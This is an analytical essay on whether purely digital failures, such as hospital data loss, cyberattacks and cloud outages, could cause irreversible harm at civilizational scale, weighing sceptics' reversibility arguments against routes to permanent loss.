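# Whether a Purely Digital Failure Could Do Irreversible Harm to a Civilization

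## What counts as purely digital, irreversible and civilizational

Hospitals, banks, courts and land registries now keep most of their records in databases and do most of their daily work through software. When that software fails, engineers nearly always get it running again. Sceptics of digital catastrophe argue that damage done by software never lasts, because people can rebuild data from copies and reinstall code. Their opponents reply that getting software working again does not recover a record nobody copied, restore an institution that fell apart during the outage, or reverse a shift in the balance of power that happened in the meantime. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but a good part of it is about words, because "digital", "irreversible" and "civilizational" each have a loose sense that favours one side.

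### Where a failure begins and what it hits first

A purely digital failure begins in software or data and at first leaves people, buildings and machines physically unharmed. A failure's cause and first effect can each be digital or physical, which gives four combinations, and only the one in which both are digital counts as purely digital.

| | First effect is digital | First effect is physical |
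|---|---|---|
| **Cause is digital** | A faulty script overwrites a hospital's database | Malicious code drives a centrifuge until it breaks |
| **Cause is physical** | A fire burns down a data centre and the records in it | An earthquake brings down a hospital |

Data-centre fires are often cited in this debate and are easy to misuse. A fire shows how long people cope without their data, what they manage to reconstruct and what they give up on, but not whether software could destroy that data. Fire destroys only what is in the building, whereas a script with the right permissions can reach copies on another continent but can't affect a tape in a cupboard. Smaller cases need the same caution. Digital Health News' *Nottingham University Hospitals IT issues resolved after power outage* (2023) relayed a journalist's account of a power failure that knocked out computers and Wi-Fi across an English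 hospital trust. The effect was digital, but the cause was an electrical fault in the uninterruptible power supply, the equipment meant to keep the computers running through a power cut.

It is harder to decide whether a failure still counts as purely digital if it later causes physical harm. Data Center Dynamics' *UK hospitals in Nottingham hit by IT failure prevents blood tests* describes an IT outage one September that stopped two hospitals from running blood tests. Nothing physical had broken. The hospitals rationed what testing they could do, putting cancer and pre-operative samples first. If the outage had lasted longer, some patients would have been physically harmed by late diagnosis or cancelled surgery.

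If "purely digital" excludes all later physical consequences, it excludes that harm and every death from hunger, cold or missing medicine that a longer and wider outage might cause. The sceptic then wins most of the argument by definition, and only lost records, broken institutions and shifts of power remain to argue about. If later physical consequences count, a digital failure can in principle do as much harm as the loss of everything that depends on software. How much it does then depends largely on reserve time, meaning how long people can manage on stocks and improvised methods before lasting harm begins. The wider reading is better because people who worry about a month without payments are worried about more than the ledgers.

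### What backup and redeployment bring back

A backup is a copy of data, kept apart from the original, that engineers can use to restore it. Redeployment means reinstalling a version of a program that is known to work, on the same machines or on new ones. Redeployment restores a system's function, so a booking system, for example, can take bookings again. But the system's earlier data will be missing unless engineers restore it from a backup, which contains only what somebody chose to copy, as it was when the last backup ran.

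Data that no system ever saved cannot be recovered, even by reinstalling all the software. Patient Safety Learning, a British patient-safety organisation, shared an October 2025 trade-press report about monitors that trace a baby's heart rate during labour. At one hospital group, traces from one make of monitor were not being stored as expected. Such traces are often critical evidence when a family sues for negligence.

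How much a backup can do also depends on what went wrong. The mildest case is loss of access, where the data is intact but nobody can reach it. Tavistock and Portman's *Restoration of patient records system and your data*, a statement from a London mental-health trust, describes a patient-record system outage that lasted from August until late November. The supplier, and later outside auditors, confirmed that no patient data had gone missing. A much shorter outage can still affect many people. CNA's *'Preventable lapse' by service provider caused 9.5-hour public healthcare IT outage* (2026) reports that Singapore's failure of 13 October led to about 4,000 outpatient appointments being rescheduled.

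An integrity failure, in which data remains available but is wrong, is worse than a deletion because nobody knows which version to trust. People notice a deletion quickly, but they may not notice a wrong dosage or account balance for months, while routine backups keep copying the errors. Restoring a copy from before the corruption then means losing every correct entry made since.

A backup cannot undo a leak. University Hospital Southampton apologised for a spreadsheet of 42,000 lines on maternity appointments, published in November 2020 in response to a freedom-of-information request. A reader who manipulated its summary table could uncover the home postcode, date of birth and NHS number of people who had attended certain appointments. The hospital still had all its data but had lost control over who else had it. In a leak, the harm comes from how easily people can copy data, which is the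 same property sceptics rest their case on.

### Four senses of "irreversible"

A small accident in 2026 helps separate the senses of "irreversible" more clearly than an imagined catastrophe would. On 18 August, staff at Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust were copying a radiotherapy database so that colleagues could use it for reporting. They ran prepared instructions that had worked on another system, but nobody changed a setting that needed changing first. The process overwrote the Trust's old maternity records, which covered women and babies treated between September 2011 and November 2022.

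According to the Trust's statement, summarised in *The backup that saved the data and lost the evidence* (Heaton, 2026), staff raised the alarm within minutes, outside specialists came in, and the notes, observations and test results were recovered. They came from an old backup, according to *Bolnišnica si je pobrisala desetletje izvidov* (Monitor, 2026), a report in a Slovenian computing magazine. The history of who had viewed the records was not fully recovered, and the Trust concedes that in most cases it may be unable to confirm whether a particular person looked at a particular record during those eleven years. It notified the data-protection regulator and the police. The police are investigating deaths and serious injuries among mothers and babies at its hospitals, and are now assessing whether the loss affects that inquiry.

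Was the damage irreversible? That depends on which of these claims is meant:

- the old state cannot be restored;
- the function cannot be replaced;
- the harm cannot be compensated;
- the earlier path cannot be rejoined.

Restoration brings back the same data, system or institution that was lost. Nottingham restored its clinical records but could not restore most of the viewing history. Replacement recovers the function through something new, while the original stays lost. The Trust can log every viewing from now on, but a viewing history is mainly used to answer questions about the past, and a new log cannot show who opened a file in 2014. *Second Statement of Dr Shehmar* (Shehmar, 2026), by the Trust's medical director, describes how such a history is used in a different case, an investigation into staff who may have looked at records improperly. Investigators weigh each recorded access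 against the reason the employee gives for it, which they could not do without the record, and a manager then decides whether the employee faces a disciplinary hearing.

A court can order a payment to a patient whose privacy somebody invaded, but at Nottingham the lost history is the evidence that such a patient would need. Nobody can yet tell whether the police investigation can return to its earlier path. It will carry on as it would have done if the police can do without the history, but if the gap closes a line of inquiry, a later discovery of the missing logs might come too late to reopen it. Recovering data does not always reveal what happened to it. BBC News' *Parents' plea to NHS maternity data loss perpetrator* covers an earlier, separate loss at the same Trust, in which somebody had "most likely" deleted a file of maternity data on purpose. The Trust recovered the file, but police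 could not establish who had deleted it.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein works through a similar ambiguity in environmental law. Every loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs one way, so he identifies two narrower meanings. The first comes from the economics of option value. A step is irreversible in this sense when it closes off choices that a decision-maker might want later, after learning more, so it can be worth paying now to keep them open. The second is incommensurability, the loss of something so distinctive that no money or substitute makes up for it. Option value corresponds to the path that cannot be rejoined, and incommensurability to the harm that cannot be compensated. They also lead to different precautions. Option value is a reason to keep the old system and its logs for a few more years even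 though nobody can name a use for them, while incommensurability is a reason to find out beforehand which records have no substitute.

The most workable standard for the wider dispute combines restoration and replacement. A loss is irreversible when there is no realistic way to restore what was lost or replace it adequately. This standard somewhat favours the sceptic, because the destruction of an original does not count as irreversible if something else can do its job. How much the sceptic's opponents can claim depends on what counts as an adequate replacement, and compensation and path both bear on that. A new land register that does everything the old one did but lists different owners is a poor substitute for the families who lost their land.

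### Civilizational scale and the arithmetic of permanence

Harm reaches civilizational scale when it affects the basic functions (food, energy, money, law, government) of most of the world or of a large, interdependent part of it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. It lists the scale of the damage and its potential irreversibility as separate criteria, along with collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms and interconnections that let a failure spread unpredictably. Singapore's outage was widespread but ended within a day, while Nottingham's loss was local and, in one respect, probably permanent. Neither is an example of the harm the opponents fear, which is both widespread and permanent, and many cases of each kind would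 not add up to one.

Philosophers who study the worst outcomes define them mainly by their permanence. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) covers events that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord treats extinction as one of several such outcomes, including unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but never rebuild civilization. A collapse that ended after three centuries would be appalling, but it would fall outside both definitions.

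Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, build on this literature and distinguish three permanent endpoints. Human extinction means no humans remain alive. Irreversible civilizational collapse means humans may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it, though it may remain numerous and prosperous. They count a civilization as recovered even if it replaces today's institutions or technologies instead of recreating them.

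All three endpoints are much stricter than irreversible harm at civilizational scale. A continent that permanently lost its property records and settled into a new distribution of land would have suffered such harm without coming near any of them. Showing that software cannot end civilization therefore does not rule out permanent damage to one.

Sienicki and Sienicki also give an identity that shows where the two sides part. Write C for a civilization-scale catastrophe, E for the event that at least one permanent endpoint occurs, and Q for the probability of avoiding all of them given the catastrophe. Every way of reaching E either involves C or does not, so the two probabilities add up:

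P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The product follows from the ordinary multiplication rule, since 1 − Q is the probability of a permanent outcome given the catastrophe, and it requires no independence assumption. Sienicki and Sienicki define C as a catastrophe brought about through AI, but the algebra holds for any catastrophe. It also holds for milder permanent outcomes if Q is redefined to match.

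To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 2 per cent, Q is 95 per cent, and the chance of a permanent outcome without any catastrophe is 0.3 per cent. The catastrophe then contributes 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent, making the total chance of a permanent outcome 0.4 per cent. If better backups and recovery plans raise Q to 99 per cent, the catastrophe's contribution falls to 0.02 per cent, but the total falls only to 0.32 per cent. Even if Q were 100 per cent, the total would still be 0.3 per cent. Sceptics mostly argue that Q is close to one, and they may be right. But they also need to address permanent outcomes that arrive without a catastrophe, for example through a gradual handover of decisions that nobody can later take back.

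Q is also easy to overestimate, because it is the chance of avoiding all the endpoints. Suppose that after a catastrophe the chance of avoiding extinction is 99.9 per cent, of avoiding irreversible collapse 97 per cent, and of avoiding disempowerment 96 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying such figures, since the endpoints may share causes. If we don't know how much the endpoints overlap, we can say only that Q lies between 92.9 per cent, if no two ever occur together, and 96 per cent, if disempowerment occurs whenever either of the others does. People who point out only that humanity would survive are using the 99.9 per cent figure alone, which leaves out nearly all of the risk.

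The identity alone provides no estimates, and it does not show that a catastrophe caused the permanent outcome that followed. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. That claim needs evidence about why restoration would remain impossible. In October the London trust had been without its patient records for two months, but it had access again by the end of November. At Nottingham, the case for permanence depends on whether any other trace survives of who opened those files, not on how many weeks have passed since August. The Trust's phrase "in most cases" leaves open the possibility that a few traces survive.

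## The sceptics' case that digital damage can be undone

If more of Nottingham's viewing history turns up, it will be because computers constantly copy data into logs, caches and forgotten backups. Sceptics rely on this copying and on three other premises that have less to do with computers. Hardly anyone sets out the whole argument in one place. It comes mostly from political scientists, security analysts and insurance researchers, nearly all of whom have deliberate attacks in mind, although much of their reasoning also applies to accidents.

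### Four steps from failure to repair

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. A software failure leaves factories, cables, trained staff and their know-how in place.
2. Information is cheap to copy, so a copy of the missing data usually survives somewhere, or people can rebuild it from other records.
3. The owners of a broken system lose money or authority every day it is down, so they have strong reasons to repair it.
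4. In the meantime people improvise with paper, cash, telephones and rival suppliers.

If all four hold, a digital failure ends in either restoration or replacement.

Sommer and Brown (2011) made an early and fairly complete version of this case in *Reducing Systemic Cybersecurity Risk*, a study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They asked whether a cyber event could be as devastating as a pandemic or the banking crisis of 2007–10. For each of a series of scenarios, they worked out what would trigger it, how long it would last, what would help recovery and how far it might spread. Almost none qualified as a global shock. In many scenarios the event destroyed nothing physical, so engineers had to repair only software or data. The internet's designers had built it to route traffic around failures. In the past, fixes for new malicious software had appeared within days,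 and floods of junk traffic aimed at a website had seldom lasted longer than a day. If one bank went down, a rival could often take on some of its essential business.

Sommer and Brown also argued, drawing partly on the RAND analyst Martin Libicki, that bigger attacks are likely to prompt their own repair. The longer an attack runs, the more chances defenders have to detect it, route around it and trace it. A larger attack also gives engineers more data for finding the fault and suppliers a stronger incentive to fix it. By contrast, a stronger earthquake leaves fewer passable roads for repair crews.

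The first step is almost true by definition when a purely digital failure begins, but recovery depends on whether the plant and people are still there and able to work when the software comes back. The second step is qualified by the word "usually". Sommer and Brown wrote that many government departments and large businesses had backups and contingency plans, not that all did. Backups are also useless in a common-cause failure, where one cause disables several supposedly independent copies or safeguards at once.

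Owners' incentives can fail too. Sommer and Brown point out that a business may rationally spend too little on security when the cost of a breach falls mainly on others. The same applies to recovery. A hospital needs its clinical notes every day and will pay a great deal to get them back. The record of who viewed them matters most to patients who suspect that somebody looked at their files, and those patients have no say over the recovery budget.

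The fourth step was already weakening in 2011. Sommer and Brown warned that governments and businesses moving services online were saving money by closing local offices and cutting the staff needed to go back to the old methods, which would leave nothing to fall back on if the online service failed. They quoted a forecast by Britain's Cyber Security Operations Centre that reliance on the internet for public services would soon pass the point of no return.

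### A pipeline and a wind farm

Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance at the University of Kent, calls the sceptics' central idea reversibility. His *What everyone misses when it comes to cyber attacks*, a short article for the World Economic Forum, places attacks on a scale of permanence. Nuclear strikes are at one end and cyberattacks near the other, with artillery and small arms in between.

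Johansmeyer's main evidence in *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* (2023) is a pair of attacks on energy companies. The first was on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the east coast of the United States. On 7 May 2021 a criminal gang called DarkSide shut it down with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, but the pipeline was working again within five days, and the insured loss came to about $10 million. The second was a missile strike on the Syvash wind farm in southern Ukraine on 3 March 2022. The staff left, the attacking force occupied the site, and nine months later the turbines still produced nothing. Johansmeyer estimated the insured loss at about twenty times Colonial's.

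The physical repair was slow because somebody had to make the parts, ship them and reach the site. Vestas, a large turbine manufacturer that had suffered its own cyberattack in 2021, indicated that supply chain shortages were hurting it more than the attack had.

Johansmeyer accepts that Colonial's recovery was easier because the company paid the ransom and DarkSide, which wanted the money, then helped undo the damage. A state or an ideological group would be less helpful, and recovery would probably take longer, although victims of the 2017 WannaCry attack got most of their operations back within weeks without the attackers' help. He also accepts that perfect recovery is difficult and sometimes impossible, but he argues that an organisation can function without it and that partial recovery gives it time to restore the rest. His principle is therefore mainly about function, and it can be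 true of a hospital that is treating patients again but is still missing some of its records.

The comparison is complicated by the fact that Syvash was occupied as well as hit by a missile. If the same missile had hit a wind farm in Denmark, engineers would have been on site within days and would then have waited only for parts. And if hackers had wiped the control system at Syvash just before the occupation, nobody from the company could have gone in to reinstall it. Much of the nine months was therefore due to who controlled the site. The case still supports the first step of the argument, since repairing a broken turbine requires factory-made parts, while a wiped computer can mostly be restored without them. But it also shows that even an easy repair has to wait until the owner can reach the equipment.

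### Soft kills and what an attacker does next

The political scientist Erik Gartzke reached a similar view by asking what an attacker would gain. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), he argues that states use force either to make an opponent change course by punishing it or to take something outright, and that both depend on lasting harm. Shutting down a power grid or an airport could be very costly, but he expects the victim to fix most such damage quickly and fairly cheaply. He calls this temporary loss of capacity a "soft kill". Threatening such an attack doesn't work well either, because an attacker who proves he can get in also shows the victim which vulnerability to fix.

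Gartzke illustrates the point with Pearl Harbor. Japan's planners wanted to cripple the United States' Pacific fleet for long enough to seize oil and other resources in South-East Asia, fortify what they had taken and negotiate from that position. They never expected to defeat the United States outright. Gartzke writes that if their bombs could only have disabled ships for hours, days or perhaps weeks, Japan would have brought a total war on itself for almost nothing, and its leaders would almost certainly have preferred not to start it.

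Gartzke accepts that a country cannot recover what it loses while its grid is down, and he treats those losses as sunk costs that should not much affect later policy. That makes sense for a strategist, but the losses still count when judging what a failure destroys for good, though most of them are losses of income, which money can make up.

His exception, which matters more, is that a soft kill is worth having if the attacker follows it with conventional force or permanently weakens the enemy in some other way. He compares it to the artillery barrages of the First World War, which cleared the enemy's trenches but gained no ground until the infantry advanced. *Making Sense of Cyberwar* (2014), his Belfer Center summary for policymakers, says the attacker must "convert short-term advantages into long-term effects" or gamble that the victim will give in.

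The harm can therefore be permanent even if engineers restore every system within a week, provided somebody used that week for entrenchment, meaning a gain of power or property made during a disruption that its holder can keep afterwards. Gartzke, who was thinking of states with armies, concluded that cyberattacks mostly help countries that are already strong, because they are the ones able to exploit the disruption. The same logic extends beyond armies, since a government, a creditor or a dominant company might also benefit from a week in which nobody else can act.

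The argument is also incomplete, because it explains only why a calculating state would seldom bother with an attack whose effects soon fade. Nobody weighs the benefits of a faulty update or a badly written script beforehand. An attack can also do lasting damage without benefiting the attacker.

### Every failure so far, or every possible failure

Sceptics who argue that digital damage gets repaired may mean that people have repaired every large digital failure so far, or they may make the stronger claim that no digital failure could do permanent harm. A single large failure that was never repaired would refute the weaker claim. History alone can't establish the stronger one, because it also covers failures that nobody has seen yet.

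James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, makes the weak claim using a strict definition of catastrophe. In CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020), he reserves the word for events that cause large-scale casualties and destruction, such as wildfires and Covid-19, and finds that no cyberattack has qualified in the 25 years since people began predicting a cyber catastrophe. He argues that modern economies are tougher than they look because people compensate for damage and rebuild quickly. He draws on the Strategic Bombing Survey, the American study of the effects of bombing in the Second World War. Pre-war planners had assumed that bombing would break civilian morale and industrial production, but resistance hardened and production recovered.

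If people could restore production under bombardment, they can presumably restore it after a software failure. The analogy is strongest for output, because one ball bearing can replace another, and much weaker for birth records and title deeds, which are not interchangeable.

Lewis adds that past performance may not predict the future. He was less guarded two years earlier in *Rethinking Cybersecurity* (Lewis, 2018), which stated that cyberattack poses no existential risk. Like the strong claim, that statement is about the future, but it concerns a far more extreme outcome than the permanent loss of a continent's property records. Most of the reasons he gave in 2020 had little to do with repair. He argued that states feared retaliation, criminals saw no profit in mass destruction, and most other groups lacked the skill. Those reasons make a catastrophe less probable, but they barely affect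 Q, the chance of avoiding a permanent outcome after one.

Sommer and Brown keep to likelihoods as well. They conclude that few single foreseeable cyber events could become a global shock, and then list the ones that might:

- an unknown flaw in the internet's basic protocols, with no quick agreement on how to fix it;
- a succession of attacks by highly skilled people who don't care whether the damage reaches their own side;
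- an exceptionally strong solar flare that hits poorly protected equipment.

Only the first two are purely digital. Sommer and Brown worried most about a combination of events, such as a cyber failure during a pandemic or flood, when the people who would normally make repairs are busy or ill.

The sceptics' boldest wording is the "always" in the title of Johansmeyer's *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024). The article compares economic losses, and Johansmeyer calls a transformative cyber loss unlikely, not impossible. Gartzke qualifies his conclusions throughout with "most" and "typically".

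Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are often counted among the sceptics because of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and argue that governments should answer catastrophic risks mainly by building resilience. Following Marchant and Stevens, they define resilience as the capacity to absorb a shock while keeping essentially the same function, structure and identity. In practice, this means taking steps beforehand to limit the damage when harm occurs, such as early-warning systems, incentives for software developers to adopt AI for defence, duties to report incidents, and more technical expertise in government.

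Narayanan and Kapoor are advising on how to prepare. They do not predict that all digital damage can be reversed, and if recovery were certain, there would be no need to invest in it. They also share some of the worries of the sceptics' opponents. They object to keeping powerful AI in a few hands partly because many applications would then rely on the same model and share its weaknesses, much as worms exploited the near-universal use of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also list concentration of power among the risks that become more important than AI catastrophe if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

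None of these authors defends the strong claim, which tends to appear when others repeat their conclusions without the qualifications. They support an intermediate claim, that permanent harm from a digital failure is possible but very unlikely. How strongly 25 years of successful repairs support that claim depends on how closely future failures resemble past ones.

### What the large events have cost

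Johansmeyer has done more than anyone else to quantify past cyber catastrophes. His *Rewriting History* (2026) counts an event as a cyber catastrophe if it hit a significant number of victims and caused at least $800 million of economic losses in 2025 dollars. This excludes very costly attacks on a single company, such as the 2017 Equifax data breach. He chose $800 million because a $1 billion threshold would have excluded two events, and smaller events attract too little publicity for anyone to find loss estimates.

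Twenty-four events between 1998 and 2024 pass the test, most of them viruses and worms. The most expensive since 2008 is NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused $13 billion in losses. The total loss varies with the version of the dataset. Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* gives $326.4 billion for the same years, and its average of $13.1 billion per event implies 25 events rather than 24. The losses listed in the 2026 version add up to about $356 billion, and inflation explains only part of the difference. The earlier article also gives three incompatible totals for its four newest events, and one of these, $810 billion, is an obvious mistake.

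In every version, the losses are small compared with those from natural disasters. Johansmeyer compared an earlier list of 21 events, which cost $310.4 billion, with roughly $4.3 trillion of natural-disaster losses between 1998 and 2021, nearly fourteen times as much. Johansmeyer (2025) found in *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* that the gap had widened. Natural disasters cost $280 billion in 2023 and $318 billion in 2024, so one bad year cost almost as much as 27 years of cyber catastrophes.

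About 93 per cent of the $356 billion in cyber losses dates from before 2009, and the seven events since then account for about $24 billion. Johansmeyer takes this as a sign that defences have matured.

He admits that the underlying estimates are weak. He gathered 93 of them from twenty sources, several of which were popular lists of the worst computer viruses that may have copied one another. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998 he found only a range from $250 million to "several billion", settled on $1 billion, and conceded that one could fairly call this "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". For the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 he found estimates of $1.7 billion from one analytics firm and $5.4 billion from another, and used the lower figure because it fitted better with what insurers reported.

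The largest entries are among the least reliable. Three worms, Klez, SoBig and MyDoom, make up just over half of the total, and for each one Johansmeyer relied on estimates from the security firm mi2g, which critics at the time accused of spreading fear. If mi2g's figures were several times too high, the total would be even smaller, which would support the sceptics' case. But the apparent decline since 2008 would also be much smaller, which would weaken the evidence that defences have matured.

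The larger problem is that the dataset measures cost, which is a poor guide to permanence. SoBig tops the list at $73 billion, yet hardly anybody remembers it now. Nottingham's missing viewing history may be gone for good, but it has no market price, so no loss of that kind could reach an $800 million threshold. Johansmeyer's figures are decent evidence that economies can absorb the cost of failures like those of the past quarter-century, but they can't show whether anything without a price was lost.

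### How long five repairs took

Repair times are more direct evidence of whether damage is permanent. The five failures below were all purely digital. Three were attacks, and the other two, at CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services (AWS), were accidents. The dates come mostly from the companies and governments that made the repairs, and they had some reason to announce success early.

| Failure | Scale | Basic service | Full service | Known to be unrecovered |
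|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | About 24 million mobile customers in Ukraine | 1–2 days | About 8 days | Income, including some $95 million of free service given as compensation |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide | Hours to several days | About 10 days for 99 per cent | Cancelled flights and appointments |
| Ukraine's state registers, December 2024 | About 60 registers, including property, companies and births | About 2 weeks for the main registers | About 1 month | No confirmed loss of entries; weeks of delayed transactions |
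| AWS, October 2025 | Thousands of companies' online services | About 3 hours | About 15 hours | Sales and transactions missed that day |
| Jaguar Land Rover, September 2025 | One carmaker and some 5,000 other British organisations | About 5 weeks | About 10–11 weeks | Weeks of production; control over stolen data |

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash as they started. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the crashed machines could not stay online long enough to receive a correction, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file. These manual repairs complicate Johansmeyer's explanation of why digital repairs are quick. He stresses that they are concentrated in fewer places than physical repairs, such as replacing the 22,000 power poles that Hurricane Ida destroyed in 2021. CrowdStrike's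 customers had millions of machines to visit, but they finished within days because each visit took minutes and needed no spare parts.

The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, was worse because it destroyed data instead of only blocking access to it. Ukraine's security service said the attackers wiped thousands of virtual servers. All four steps of the sceptics' argument still held, because the masts and engineers remained and customers queued for rival operators' SIM cards while they waited.

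The attack on Ukraine's state registers came closest to the loss that the sceptics' opponents fear. The hackers claimed to have deleted both the originals and the backups, but the Justice Ministry restored the registers from surviving copies. This is probably the best single case for the second step.

At AWS, which rents out computing power to other companies, a fault in automated software erased the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. Engineers restored the address by hand in under three hours. By then, other AWS services that depended on the database had built up a backlog that took another twelve hours to clear.

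Jaguar Land Rover took the longest to recover, although far fewer customers were cut off than at the other four organisations. It shut down its systems to contain an intrusion, and its factories made no cars for about five weeks. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to protect the supply chain. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such incidents, put the cost to the economy at about £1.9 billion.

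So repair time did not rise with the number of machines or customers affected. This favours the sceptics, because it suggests that a failure can spread worldwide without becoming harder to undo. But none of the five failures approached civilizational scale. Even the most widespread, the CrowdStrike failure, affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. In every case the repairers also had working electricity, telephones and payment systems, and suppliers who were not dealing with the same emergency. The date on which Jaguar Land Rover's production returned to normal also does not show how many of its suppliers, if any, ran out of money before then.

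## The case that repairing software does not repair what depended on it

Restarting Jaguar Land Rover's factories would not have saved a supplier that had gone bankrupt a week earlier. People who argue that a digital failure could do irreversible harm rely on losses of this kind. They can accept every recorded repair time because they look for permanent damage in the things that depend on a system.

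Some of them concede the point about software outright. In *Beyond data breaches*, a report for the insurer Zurich and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Healey (2014) wrote that past incidents had broken only software and silicon, which people could recreate or replace "with relative ease". He added that no attack in 25 years had been both widespread and persistent. Healey expected worse once the internet controlled things made of concrete and steel, but a failure that starts with physical damage, such as a broken dam, is not purely digital.

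His idea of a "Lehman moment", after the bank whose bankruptcy deepened the 2008 financial crisis, is more relevant here. In this scenario, a large cloud provider loses everyone's data over a weekend. The companies that relied on it stop work, then the companies that relied on their deliveries, and eventually businesses stop trusting the internet. Getting the provider's servers running again at that stage would not undo the later stoppages or restore that trust.

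### Three routes to a permanent loss

Suppose a faulty update takes down a country's land registry and its main payment network for six weeks, and then engineers get both working perfectly again. The update might still have erased a year of land transfer records that nobody had backed up and that buyers can't replace from their own papers. A savings bank might have run out of cash in the fourth week and closed for good. Or the government might have let one company run an emergency payment service, which by the sixth week was in every shop and had a twenty-year contract.

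These are small examples of lost records, a destroyed institution and entrenchment. Each route needs two things to be true.

| Route | During the failure | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lost records | Every usable copy goes | Nobody can reconstruct the contents from other evidence |
| Destroyed institution | The organisation fails before service returns | Nothing adequate takes its place |
| Entrenchment | Somebody is able to exploit the gap | They can keep what they gained |

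For the harm to be civilizational, it must also reach far beyond one savings bank.

A sceptic can block any one route by showing that either of its conditions fails, but has to block all three to rule out permanent harm. Multiplying the chances of a route's two conditions gives the risk of permanent loss only if the conditions are independent. For example, if there is a one-in-ten chance that every copy is lost and an independent one-in-twenty chance that nobody can reconstruct the contents, the risk is one in two hundred. But an attacker who hunts down the backups may also delete the emails and scanned deeds that people would use for reconstruction, in which case the risk could be as high as one in twenty.

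None of the routes requires the software to stay broken. A quick repair helps because it leaves less time for a bank to fail or a company to take over under contract. But a repair that comes too late does not reopen the bank or cancel the contract, and reinstalling a database does not restore its lost entries. Working software can even help people keep what they gained from the failure, since a working land registry will show whatever list of owners its new managers have loaded.

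Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that a single action can have lasting consequences even if the system that took it never runs again. They add that a society can keep its equipment, expertise and knowledge but lose the ability to bring them together where people need them. This weakens the first step of the sceptics' argument, which relies on the plant and the engineers surviving.

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, compare society to a ball resting in a valley. The ball rolls back after a small push, but a big enough push carries it over a ridge into another valley. Society can likewise stay in a new state after the shock that caused it has ended, because feedbacks within the society keep it there. For example, a bank run can continue after the cash machines come back on if withdrawals frighten other customers into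 withdrawing.

Arnscheidt and colleagues call the picture vastly oversimplified, and a shock can do great damage without pushing anything over a ridge. One of their examples is the *Ever Given*, the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021. The blockage cost billions of dollars in lost trade, but ships were using the canal again within a week. Opponents therefore have to show that a particular bank, court or registry is near a ridge, not just that its failure would be expensive.

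### Manheim's fragile world

Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, gives a reason to think societies drift towards such ridges without noticing. He starts from Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Manheim suggests that a civilization could also fail by accumulating technologies that are individually harmless. Most new technologies make something more efficient, usually by removing spare capacity, and add one more thing that has to keep working. If this continues indefinitely, he argues, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

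His example is a farm. It once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and a farmer who lost one of these could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm needs satellite positioning, specialised chips, and remote servers that analyse its data. If a dairy farmer runs inventory and ordering on somebody else's servers and those servers go down, the farmer may not know what feed is in stock or how much to order, and could be unable to feed the cows. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, similarly warns that large-scale AI in farming could expose food supply chains to cascading accidents and cyberattacks.

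Manheim gives a simple formula for a system that needs all of its parts. If part *i* fails with probability F<sub>i</sub>, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F<sub>1</sub>)(1 − F<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − F<sub>N</sub>)

Each bracket is the chance that one part keeps working, and their product is the chance that all of them do. If every part has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a farm with three parts has a 0.3 per cent chance of stopping that year. With 100 equally reliable parts the chance is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5 per cent, and with 1,000 it is 63 per cent.

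The formula treats failures as independent, but Manheim worries most about failures that happen together. If 1,000 farms each have that 9.5 per cent chance of stopping and all use separate suppliers, about 95 stop in a typical year and some 900 neighbours can help them. If they all depend on the same 100 suppliers, no farm stops in most years, but roughly once a decade they all stop at once. The average number of stoppages is the same in both cases, but when every farm stops, none can help the others. With shared suppliers, the chance of ten years in a row without a stoppage is about 37 per cent, so such a decade would be weak evidence that the farms were safe.

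Shared suppliers can be hard to see. Carmakers learned after the 2011 tsunami in Japan that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Healey warned of the same problem in computing, where a company might spread its work over several contractors and then find that they all rented servers from one cloud provider.

Manheim is explicit about what his hypothesis assumes, and says that it fails if any one of these is false:

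- at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, keeps getting more efficient and less resilient;
- economic growth does not make resources so abundant that robustness becomes cheap;
- fragility stays hard enough to spot that some failures come as a surprise.

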